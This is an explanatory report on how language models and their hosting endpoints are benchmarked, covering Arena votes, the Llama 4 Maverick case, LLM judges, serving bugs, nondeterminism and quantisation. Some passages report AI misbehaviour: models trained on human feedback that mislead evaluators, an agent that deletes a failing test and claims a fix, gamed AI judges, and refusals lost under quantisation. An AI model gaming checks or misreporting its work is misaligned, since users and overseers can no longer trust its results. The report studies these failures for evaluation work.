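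On 22 November 2026, Arena's (2026) text leaderboard had 9.24 million votes on 427 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, listed Kimi K3 as the highest open-weight model that week, in 22nd place with 1488. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 29th with 1482. A 39-point gap means voters would prefer Gemini 4 Carbon to Kimi K3 about 56% of the time.

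K3.1 Pro had only about 4,000 votes in mid-November, and the six-point gap between the two Kimi models is well within the error. The votes therefore don't clearly contradict Raschka's index of benchmark results, which puts K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models.

The open models also look closer to the frontier in votes than on hard benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1458 points on Arena, 69 behind the leader. In CAISI's evaluation, it was 460 points behind GPT-5.5, an older model than Gemini 4 Carbon. On both scales, 400 points represents a tenfold change in odds, but Arena measures the odds of winning a vote and CAISI the odds of solving a task. This suggests that models differ far less in everyday chat than in difficult work.

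For an open-weight model, the votes also depend on the endpoint Arena uses. Arena lists two copies of Llama 3.1 405B, one in a 16-bit format and one in FP8. In mid-November they scored 1336 and 1334, each plus or minus 4, so halving the precision made no detectable difference in about 100,000 combined votes. Detecting a true two-point gap would take more than 100,000 votes in direct comparisons alone, and the lower precision might still hurt performance on long tasks that few voters try.

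Most entries on the text leaderboard don't name a provider, but Arena has distinguished between hosts for some image models. In September 2025 it listed copies of ByteDance's Seedream 4 on the hosting platform fal separately from the one on ByteDance's own endpoint because of differences in hosting.

### The Llama 4 Maverick case

When Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena leaderboard score that came from a different model. The launch post by Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, credited the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version". That score ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Many readers assumed that it belonged to the weights they could download.

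Users soon noticed that the downloadable model wrote differently from the experimental version. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, with the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental version consistently gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, and suggested that Meta had tuned it for the leaderboard. The correction for style moved the experimental version from second place to fifth, and Arena's later correction for emoji and positive tone also lowered its rank.

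In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It added that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena promised to change its rules and added the released version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd. By November 2026, that version was 260th, with many newer models above it.

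Meta did not dispute that the two versions were different. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the experimental version was optimised for chat (also reported in AiNews' *Meta’s Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings*). Al-Dahle denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained on test sets, and attributed reports of uneven quality to hosting services that had not finished setting up the new models. Faulty endpoints may well have affected some users. But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave a simpler explanation for the ranking in an interview excerpted by Willison (2025), saying that it had been "relatively easy" for Meta to tune a version of Maverick that could be near the top, and that the released model had no such tuning.

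There is little reason to doubt the votes. The experimental version was still ninth in a simple ranking of July 2025 data published in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, so people went on preferring its answers. But the votes did not measure the released weights. Those weights did fairly well on benchmarks for their time, ranking 15th of 101 models at release, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page.

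### The dispute over private testing

Later that April, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that the whole leaderboard favoured a few large companies. A company could test many variants anonymously and publish only the best one's score. They analysed about two million votes and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the three months before Llama 4, while Google had tested 10.

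This raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. To demonstrate this, the team submitted two identical copies of its own Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. If a company submitted 27 identical copies with the same margin of error, about 21 points either way, the highest score would be about 22 points too high on average.

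Arena replied that the two scores had overlapping intervals, so the difference was not unusual. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the charge that companies can exploit ordinary noise. Arena's better argument was that the advantage from a lucky score disappears as new votes arrive. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero after that. It also objected that the researchers had arbitrarily chosen the spread of scores used to simulate the gain in their paper. Singh and colleagues give that simulated gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another, so neither figure deserves much weight.

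New votes do not remove the advantage of choosing between versions that really differ. Two candidate versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Arena considers this kind of selection a benefit because a good test should help developers find their best model. That depends on how closely Arena voters' preferences match those of other users. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, complained that the operators' first replies skipped this issue, and asked them to publish how many variants each company had tried and how they scored.

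The second charge was unequal access to data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. A company that serves its own model sees every prompt that Arena sends to it. Developers of open-weight models are at a disadvantage when an outside provider hosts their model, because they have to rely on public data or ask for 20% of the prompts and votes involving it.

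Arena countered that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard, not 8.8% as the paper implied. This part of the dispute is mostly about definitions. The paper's 8.9% covers only fully open-source models, whose developers publish more than the weights. Adding its 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to Arena's number. Arena also said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for visitors.

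To test how much Arena data help a model, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model that differed only in the share of training data that came from Arena. The version with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from the site. The version with 30% won 42.7%, and the version with 70% won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly. As Arena pointed out, a language model judged the Arena-Hard comparisons, with no human votes. The experiment makes it likely that training on Arena data helps a model on Arena, but the size of the gain in human votes is unknown.

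Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, though its code listed only 47 as retired. It had stopped showing 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones. Retired models can still distort the ranking because visitors' prompts change over time, and a model that stopped competing in 2024 keeps a rating based on prompts from that time.

Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had entered its own models and thought Arena was showing them too rarely. Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks, and that business had reached annualised revenue of $100 million by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

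In September 2025, Arena began marking the scores of anonymously tested models as "preliminary" until they received enough votes after release. This addresses the luck involved in picking the top-scoring variant, but the tag does not show how many other variants it beat.

### Language models as judges

Human votes are too slow to collect for a developer who wants to compare fifty versions of a model in an afternoon. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-4 could replace the human voters. Its benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human judges on 85% of comparisons, while the humans agreed with each other on 81%.

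"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" found that AI judges favour answers for reasons unrelated to quality. When the order of two similar answers was swapped, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time, and when its verdicts differed, it usually favoured whichever answer came first. An early Claude model was consistent in only 24% of cases. The paper tested for length bias by taking answers that contained a list and adding a reworded copy of the list, with no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 in 9%. GPT-4 and Claude also seemed to favour their own answers, but there were too few data to separate this from a real difference in quality.

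The usual remedy for position bias is to judge every pair twice, once in each order, and count contradictory verdicts as a tie. Length is harder to correct for. AlpacaEval, another early benchmark, has 805 instructions and reports how often a judge prefers a model's answer to a fixed baseline's. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that a version of GPT-4 had a win rate of 23% when asked to be brief and 64% when asked to be wordy. They then fitted a regression much like Arena's and used it to predict the verdict for two answers of equal length. This narrowed the range to 42–52% and raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

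Arena-Hard was designed to reproduce the site's ranking without human votes, and Singh and colleagues quote a 98.6% correlation between the two. A high correlation across many models is easier to achieve than it may seem, because most pairs in a long list are far apart. It is weak evidence that the judge can separate two close competitors, or two endpoints serving the same weights.

These corrections also work only if nobody is trying to fool the judge. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) described a "model" that responded to every question with the same text, written to confuse the judge. Human voters would not have preferred this text, but it won 86.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval even after the correction for length.

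In more recent studies, how well AI judges do depends heavily on the task. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) had experienced professionals compare pieces of work from their own fields, such as legal briefs and engineering plans. An automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (71%). *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) used pairs in which one answer was objectively correct and the other contained a subtle mistake. GPT-4o did only slightly better than chance, while o1-preview, a model trained to reason, chose correctly about 75% of the time. Current models are much stronger and probably make better judges, but a judge that cannot solve a problem will still struggle to tell a correct solution from a convincing wrong one.

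If an AI judge runs on a hosted endpoint, an unannounced update can change the scores of every model in the test. A published result should therefore include the judge's exact version and prompt, and the order in which it received the answers.

### What preference misses

People also have difficulty spotting convincing mistakes. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. The models had learned to sound like ChatGPT, but their scores on tests of factual knowledge had barely improved.

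Training on human approval can make this worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators a few minutes to check answers about long texts and solutions to programming problems. Training the model on human feedback did not make it better at the tasks, but evaluators accepted wrong answers more often, by 24% for the texts and 18% for the programs. Evaluators with an hour would have caught more of the errors, but visitors to voting sites rarely spend that long on one vote.

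The prompts are also unrepresentative. Singh and colleagues report that Arena limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which excludes most long documents. In one released set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about Star Trek and none mentioned Chaucer. About a fifth of the prompts in a later sample were duplicates or near-duplicates.

A vote on a single answer also reveals little about work that takes many steps. If the travel app's model never calls the weather service and makes up a forecast for Lisbon, the forecast may read as well as a real one. A coding agent can report that it has fixed a bug when it has only deleted the failing test.

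Arena has added other measures for such work. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models on what happens during real sessions, such as whether the user downloads the resulting file, complains or asks for another attempt. In October 2026 it added an Alignment Index, which counts failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished. That month it also began using a language model to judge whether each command had failed, because its old rules had counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures and had missed errors inside longer commands. Arena says the new method is more accurate, but its announcement gives no figure for how often the judge agrees with people.

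## Experiments that keep the weights and change the serving software

Researchers isolate the effect of the serving software by running the same weights on the same prompts several times and changing one part of the serving stack between runs. Some changes have no measurable effect on accuracy, while others eliminate most of a model's tool calls.

### Kimi K2's missing tool calls

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a contributor to the engine tried to reproduce Moonshot's own results for Kimi K2. The test was a set of 4,000 requests that Moonshot uses to compare providers. Moonshot's service made 1,286 tool calls in response, and all of them were valid, meaning that they matched the format declared for the tool. The contributor then ran the published weights of Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 on vLLM. This time there were 248 tool calls, and only 218 were valid.

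Three faults in the software explained most of the gap.

| Where the fault was | Correct form | Form in the failed run |
|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | The user's message, then the marker that opens the assistant's turn | The user's message, then nothing |
| An earlier assistant message with no text | The marker that opens the assistant's turn, then the marker that opens the tool calls | The same two markers, with the characters `[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]` between them |
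| The name of a tool call | `functions.search:2` | `search:2`, which the parser rejected |

The missing marker caused the most failures. Kimi's template adds it only if the engine passes a setting called "add_generation_prompt". For security, vLLM passed only the settings that a template function lists by name. Kimi's function accepted this one through a catch-all for extra settings, so vLLM dropped it without an error message. Without the marker, the model continued the conversation as plain text. The contributor found the fault by building the prompt outside vLLM and sending the finished text to a lower-level interface, which fixed most of the failures.

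The second fault affected conversations in which the assistant had already called a tool without writing anything to the user, which left an empty message in the record. When vLLM converted the messages to a standard form, it turned the empty text into a list with one empty item. Kimi's template could handle only text, so it copied the list's code into the prompt.

The third fault was in vLLM's parser, which reads the model's output. Kimi K2's official format for a call's name is `functions.<tool name>:<number>`, and the parser looked for the tool's name after the full stop. When the model left out `functions.`, the parser hit an error and discarded the whole call, even if the rest was correct. Moonshot's engineers explained that the model tends to leave it out when earlier calls in the conversation came from another system with a different format.

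Moonshot corrected its template, and the contributor proposed changes to vLLM. In the next test, valid calls rose from 218 to 1,007 according to the post's results table, or to 971 according to its text. The table gives 318 invalid calls and the text 316. The post does not explain these discrepancies, but valid calls more than quadrupled by either count. Someone who had seen only the first result could easily have concluded that the published weights were bad at using tools.

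### The Enforcer

Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the current request had not declared. For example, the model might call an image generator that appeared earlier in the conversation but was no longer available. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which vLLM did not have at the time.

The Enforcer uses constrained decoding. At each step of a tool call, it excludes every token that could not continue a call to one of the declared tools, and the engine then picks from the rest. If the travel app declares only a weather tool, the model cannot write the name of the image generator once it has begun a tool call, however high a probability it gives to those tokens. Moonshot's service also renames earlier tool calls in the conversation to the official format before the model reads them, which prevents most cases of the third fault.

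The developer's own endpoint produced no invalid calls partly because it runs the Enforcer, so a provider that runs the official weights correctly without such a component will probably produce more of them. The difference matters to customers, but it is not evidence that the provider has altered the model. Evaluators who compare a provider with "the original" should specify whether they mean the developer's service or a reference deployment of the published files.

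The model attempted 1,325 tool calls on vLLM, about as many as the 1,286 on Moonshot's service. But 18% of the attempts on vLLM were for requests that, according to the benchmark, needed no tool call, and the model attempted no call for 15% of the requests that did need one. An Enforcer that only restricts which tools the model can name would not correct these errors.

Constrained decoding can also cause new failures. *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) used it to force nine small models to produce a tool call, and every model produced a valid one in all eight trials. In longer tasks, however, the weaker models could no longer stop, and one ran for 869 turns before the researchers cut it off. Their constraint required a tool call on every turn. Moonshot's Enforcer evidently does not, since 2,679 of the 4,000 responses from its service ended without a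 tool call.

### The same weights on different engines

The Kimi K2 faults involved one model and one engine, but Tang and Zheng found similar problems elsewhere. When a request to Phi-3 or Gemma-3 included tools, Ollama, a popular program for running models on personal computers, rejected it before the model ran. The testing program saved each rejection as an ordinary message, so a simple count gave both models 0%. The same weights answered the same request on another engine, llama.cpp. By default, vLLM refused the request for both models the researchers tried, while SGLang accepted it but returned the tool call as plain text.

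Describing the tools in the prompt as well as in the request raised the share of valid tool calls from 59% to 89% for one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each model was run only eight times, which is too few to rank the models. Another model scored 34% when averaged by run but 85% when averaged by turn, because a single run got stuck in a loop of valid calls.

*The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) is the largest comparison on ordinary benchmarks. The researchers ran five models of 4 to 30 billion weights on five engines and on Hugging Face's transformers library, as the reference. They used the same GPU and 16-bit precision for every run, sent one request at a time at temperature 0, and applied the chat template themselves. The biggest gap was for a 7-billion-weight reasoning model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its larger R1. On GSM8K, a set of school maths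 problems, it scored 78.5% on the reference and 61.9% on Ollama. The answers from the two differed on 27% of the questions.

Most of that 16.6-point gap came from two defaults. Ollama added an extra start-of-text token to the prompt, and removing it raised accuracy by 7.4 points. It also applied a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. Turning this off raised accuracy by 11.7 points, probably because a worked solution has to repeat its own numbers. A tester can correct both mistakes once they know about them. On llama.cpp, SGLang and vLLM, the same model scored within a quarter of a point of the reference.

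The engines also differed by 3 to 9 points on GPQA Diamond, but each question on that benchmark is worth half a point. Pape and colleagues found no engine that was best for every model and no numerical optimisation that consistently raised or lowered scores. The 16.6-point figure is therefore a good reason to check defaults, but it greatly overstates how much a correctly configured engine is likely to change a score. Few papers make this check possible. Of the 2,257 papers that ran open models locally and released no code, only 36% named the engine.

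An output cap can lower a model's score more than any choice of engine. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) gave Qwen3-8B the same maths problems with different caps. The model got 52% right with a cap of 256 tokens, 92% with 512, and 93% with 1,024, and raising the cap to 4,096 brought no further gain. When Verma turned on the model's reasoning mode with a cap of 256, the reasoning used up all the tokens on average, and accuracy was 8%. Testers should report the share of responses that reach the cap along with the score, because it reveals this problem.

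### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

Hosted models often give different answers to the same prompt because of rounding, even at temperature 0, where the engine always picks the most likely token.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. Suppose a machine keeps four significant digits and has to add 1000, 0.4 and 0.4. The result depends on the order:

(1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 1000

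1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 1001

In the first line, the machine rounds 1000.4 down to 1000 after each addition, so both small numbers disappear. In the second line, it adds the small numbers first to get 0.8, then rounds 1000.8 up to 1001. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, keeps only two or three significant digits, and the model performs a huge number of additions for every token.

The order of addition can depend on how many other people are using the service, because an engine processes several customers' requests together in a batch. In a large batch, each GPU core can compute a whole sum for one request. In a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and then combine the parts. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding.

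*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, identifies varying batch sizes as the main reason hosted models give inconsistent answers. The usual explanation had been that GPU cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines points out that repeating the same calculation on the same batch gives exactly the same result every time.

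These differences usually don't change which token the model picks, because the most likely token is far ahead of the second most likely, but they can when the two are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two runs of one prompt. In the first, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Each run then continued from a different word, and the rest of the answers could differ completely because every token depends on all those before it.

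Thinking Machines sent Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". Both are correct, so this difference did not affect accuracy.

The company then replaced the parts of the engine that add numbers with versions that add them in the same order for any batch size. All 1,000 answers became identical. The replacements were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 requests in a separate speed test with a smaller model. Providers have little reason to accept the slowdown unless customers ask for reproducible answers.

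Accuracy can vary too, especially for models that reason at length. Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For the 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model in BF16, accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 9 points, and the length of a typical answer varied by about 9,000 tokens. On the 500 maths problems of MATH-500, the standard deviation was only 1 point. Much of the 9-point figure is therefore due to AIME's small size, since 9 points is fewer than three problems. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation almost disappeared.

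More recent experiments have found causes besides batch size. Engines often use a prefix cache, which keeps the intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuses them when another request begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested the effect of this cache on 80 tool-use conversations, sending one request at a time so batches could not vary. Without the cache, repeated runs matched in every token and every log probability. With it, Qwen2.5-7B on llama.cpp diverged from the uncached run in 37% of conversations at 16 bits and 83% at 4 bits. When the researchers restored the cache to the same state, the answers repeated exactly. The answer depended on what the server had processed before, which an outside tester cannot see or control.

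Changes in the wording of a model's outputs often make no difference to its score. Verma switched the prefix cache on and off for three models, using five sets of 200 maths problems. This changed between 34% and 47% of the outputs but moved average accuracy by less than one point. Changing the software that computes attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones, altered 39% to 55% of outputs across three models. Fewer than 1% of outputs differed between repeated runs with the same software.

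Verma's results also show why one run is weak evidence. In a first test, changing the batch size altered one of Qwen3-8B's answers at the 58th token. Verma then repeated the test five times and found no difference. An evaluator therefore cannot tell whether a provider has changed the weights by comparing two answers at temperature 0.

### How much accuracy quantisation costs

Quantisation changes the numbers a provider computes with, and many customers suspect it when a model seems worse than expected. Controlled studies compare a quantised copy with the 16-bit original on the same engine. Some copies store only the weights at lower precision, while others also reduce the precision of the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes for each request.

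*"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2024) provides the most reassuring evidence, with more than 500,000 individual evaluations of the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. The 8-bit floating-point format FP8 caused no clear loss at any size. With 8-bit integers or 4-bit weights, the average on six difficult academic benchmarks fell by at most 1.2 points.

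Losses on individual tasks were somewhat larger. With 4-bit weights, the 405B model's score on a coding test fell from 86.8% to 85.1%, and the 8B model's score on a long-document test fell from 82.8 to 81.1. With 8-bit integers, the 405B model's win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 67.4% to 64.6%. These differences are small, and a few quantised copies scored higher than the original, so part of the variation is noise.

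Careful preparation was important to this result. An earlier study had found that the 405B model scored 10 points lower with 8-bit integers than with FP8. Kurtić and colleagues reduced the gap to 0.7 points by tuning the conversion and using better sample data to set it up. A provider that advertises the same number of bits may not have prepared the model as carefully.

The losses can be much larger for reasoning models. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, tested Qwen models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The table shows the percentage-point change in average score across five benchmarks, using the best method tested for each case. The cache stores the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens.

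| Number of weights | 8-bit weights, activations and cache | 4-bit weights only | 3-bit weights only | 4-bit weights, activations and cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | +1.0 | −1.4 | −10.7 | −10.3 |
| 7 billion | +0.9 | +0.6 | −4.5 | −10.4 |
| 14 billion | +1.0 | −1.6 | −2.8 | −4.5 |
| 32 billion | +0.6 | −0.8 | −3.2 | −2.3 |

The gains in the first column are probably chance, helped by choosing the best method for each case. The losses in the last two columns are too large and consistent to be chance. The effect of "4-bit" depends on what is reduced, since reducing only the weights lowers scores slightly, while reducing everything can lower them by 10 points. It also depends on the method. With everything at 4 bits, the 32-billion-weight model lost 2.3 points with the best method and 12.2 with the worst.

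Scores fell more on harder tasks. For the same model and the best of those methods, the loss was 4.2 points on 120 AIME problems, 1.4 on MATH-500 and zero on GSM8K. A provider could therefore publish an honest result on an easy benchmark and still offer a noticeably worse model for difficult work.

Studies of specific fields found much the same pattern. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) compared five models and found negligible losses at 8 bits and substantial ones at 4 bits, though the size of the loss depended on the model and the test. *Post-Training Quantization of OpenPangu Models for Efficient Deployment on Atlas A2* (2025) found that an 8-bit copy of a 7-billion-weight model matched the original on coding tests, while combining 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations lowered scores significantly. An 8-bit copy of the 1-billion-weight version did worse than its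 original in one reasoning mode and better in another.

A single comparison is not enough to infer a rule for each type of task. Verma found that a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-14B lost 3 points on HumanEval, a coding test, and almost nothing on general knowledge or maths. The HumanEval loss was only five problems out of 164, and a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B gained 3 points on the same test.

Lower precision can also change how a model reasons. In up to 52% of the failures that *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) examined, the quantised model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. The tokens most affected by quantisation included words such as "Wait" and "But", which often start another round of reasoning. Liu and colleagues found longer answers only with aggressive quantisation, mainly in small models. When answers get longer, a tight output cap will reduce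 accuracy further.

None of these studies includes a model as large as Kimi K2. They also used models that were quantised from 16-bit originals after training, so their results provide little evidence about a model such as Kimi K3, whose official weights are already mostly 4-bit.

### Average accuracy and individual answers

An unchanged average can hide many changed answers. Let a be the number of questions that go from right to wrong after a change, b the number that go from wrong to right, and n the total. Then

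change in accuracy = (b − a) / n

flip rate = (a + b) / n

In an extreme case, *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on choosing the better of two answers for roughly 3,000 pairs, then repeated the test with a 4-bit copy. The copy misjudged 94 pairs that the original had judged correctly, and correctly judged 96 that the original had misjudged. Accuracy rose by 0.07 percentage points, although 6.4% of the judgements had changed. For a smaller Qwen model, 38% changed. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) reports that Dutta and colleagues had described the same effect earlier.

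The explanation resembles the one for temperature 0. Suppose the original model prefers one answer by a margin m, and quantisation adds random noise with a typical size of σ. The choice flips when the noise is larger than the margin and points the other way, which happens with probability

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the margin is half the typical noise, the chance of a flip is about 31%. If it is twice the noise, the chance is about 2%. This formula closely matched the flips in six models that score answers directly, though it worked less well for models that write out their judgements.

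*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) also found that flips were concentrated among uncertain answers. The original version of one of the two models tested gave its preferred answer a probability below 70% on 16% of the questions. Those questions accounted for 98% of the flips in FP8 and 86% in a 4-bit format. At 4 bits, 11 of about 18,000 confident answers also flipped.

A company that wants a good average may not care about flips, but one that has tested its app on particular cases may find that some of them no longer work. Some flips are also more serious than others. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), storing the cache at 4 bits turned some refusals of harmful requests into compliance, far more often in one model than in another.

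Counting flips is a more sensitive test than comparing averages. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) counts flips too, but relies mainly on the share of probability that would have to move to turn one model's distribution into the other's. Flips also occur when the weights are unchanged. In Verma's prefix-cache experiment, turning on the cache alone changed 1.5% of Qwen3-8B's answers from right to wrong and 1.4% from wrong to right. A 3% flip rate between an endpoint and a reference deployment is therefore not evidence of quantisation if ordinary changes in caching or batching produce as many flips.

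## The same benchmark run on many providers

Controlled experiments show what can go wrong when a company hosts a model. To find out how often these problems occur in live services, testers run the same benchmark with the same settings on every provider that sells the model. This finds bad endpoints quickly, but it is less useful for explaining why they are bad, because providers may differ in software, precision, hardware and limits at once.

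### gpt-oss-120b in August 2025

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025. Within a week, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models and the services that host them, had tested it on eleven providers. Scores varied most on AIME 2025, which the company ran 32 times on each endpoint at high reasoning effort. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reproduced the median scores. Six providers, including Fireworks and Together, scored 93.3%, or 28 of the 30 problems. Groq scored 86.7%, Amazon 83.3% and Microsoft's Azure 80.0%. CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed copies of models, scored 36.7%.

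A Microsoft engineer soon traced Azure's result to an old version of vLLM, which ignored the customer's choice of reasoning effort and ran every request at medium. Microsoft updated the software, and by 20 August Azure and Groq had both reached 93.3%. Amazon had fallen to 80.0%, a difference of only one problem. No one has shown that Azure's weights were wrong, but a tester who used only Azure before the update might have published 80% as the model's score.

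Clark (2025), in *Provider Variance*, a post on OpenRouter's blog, reports that the spread among providers had narrowed considerably by September, and argues that providers need time to get a new model running well. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, however, Epoch AI considers bugs and instability at providers the biggest source of error in evaluations, particularly for new models. According to The Decoder, when Epoch ran GPQA Diamond on GLM-4.6 through 15 providers, Together and Fireworks scored around 80%, while Mancer and AtlasCloud scored below 40%.

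### The Endpoint Accuracy Index

Comparing hosts with each other will not reveal a fault they all share. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) therefore launched the Endpoint Accuracy Index, which compares each endpoint with a reference deployment that the company runs itself. In the current version, described in *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, the reference runs the developer's official weights at the highest recommended precision, usually on vLLM or SGLang. The company publishes the software versions and launch settings, so a provider that disputes a result can rebuild the reference.

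Each endpoint takes three tests.

| Test | What it covers | Tasks | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-500 | Tool calls, from the Berkeley leaderboard | 500 | 3 |
| HLE-250 | Hard academic questions, from Humanity's Last Exam | 250 | 10 |
| AA-LCR-25 | Questions about roughly 100,000 tokens of documents | 25 | 25 |

The testers run 4,625 attempts on each endpoint. They use the developer's recommended temperature and the highest reasoning mode, longest output and largest context that the endpoint supports.

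The index is the average of three ratios. If T, R and L are the endpoint's scores for tool calling, reasoning and long context, and T₀, R₀ and L₀ are the reference's, then

index = (100 / 3) × (T/T₀ + R/R₀ + L/L₀)

One endpoint for GLM-5.3 Flash scored 22.3% on HLE-250, where the reference scored 55.4%, a ratio of 0.40. If the endpoint had matched the reference on the other two tests, its index would be (100 / 3) × (1 + 0.40 + 1), or about 80. An endpoint with an index of 80 can therefore work normally for most purposes but perform very poorly on long reasoning. Artificial Analysis includes only endpoints with an index of at least 90 in its chart of providers' cost and speed, but an endpoint can score 30% below the reference on one test and still reach 90 if it matches the reference on the other two.

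Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), published on 9 November, gives results for 103 endpoints, measured between 8 October and 4 November. Each result has a 95% confidence interval, which the company calculates from the variation between runs of both the endpoint and the reference. It counts an endpoint as below the reference only if the whole interval is under 100.

| Model | Endpoints | Below the reference | Range of the index |
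|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22 | 0 | 97.5 to 101.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 10 | 67.2 to 99.3 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 22 | 5 | 78.6 to 104.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16 | 5 | 78.2 to 104.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 12 | 2 | 91.0 to 101.5 |
| Muse Spark Open | 5 | 2 | 93.4 to 99.9 |

Of the 103 endpoints, 24 fell below the reference. If all 103 had been perfect copies, chance would have put about 2.5% of them, or two or three, below it. Most of the 24 shortfalls must therefore be real. The other 79 endpoints may not be perfect copies either. The average margin of error is 4.3 points either way, so a host that has lost 2% or 3% of the model's accuracy will usually pass.

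Hosting problems can last long after a model's release. Nearly a third of gpt-oss-120b's endpoints were still below the reference after fifteen months. All 22 endpoints for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed, although its version number (1017) suggests it had only just come out. The difficulty of serving a model seems to matter at least as much as how long providers have been serving it.

Some endpoints beat the reference. The two highest scores, 104.2 and 104.0, are within the margin of error, so they may be due to chance. At the index's launch, DeepSeek's own endpoint for V4 Pro also scored slightly above the reference. The reference is one competent installation of the weights, and another may be better. If the reference has a bug or a bad run, every endpoint for that model looks better than it should. This is a practical concern, since the reference for Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-weight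 model from Meta, needed a fix to SGLang's tool-call parser before it could be used.

The company also made the index deliberately hard by choosing subsets that give extra weight to the hardest questions and to the tool-calling tasks that best distinguish one model or host from another. A customer who asks short questions will notice a much smaller difference than a score of 80 suggests.

The index is not designed to measure failed requests, which customers who send a lot of traffic may notice more. If Artificial Analysis has run a test more than once on the same day, it uses the run with the fewest errors. It reports reliability separately. In its *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, 16 of 28 endpoints had no failed requests, but one failed 18.9% of the time. The highest price for the model was 21 times the lowest.

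### Why endpoints score low

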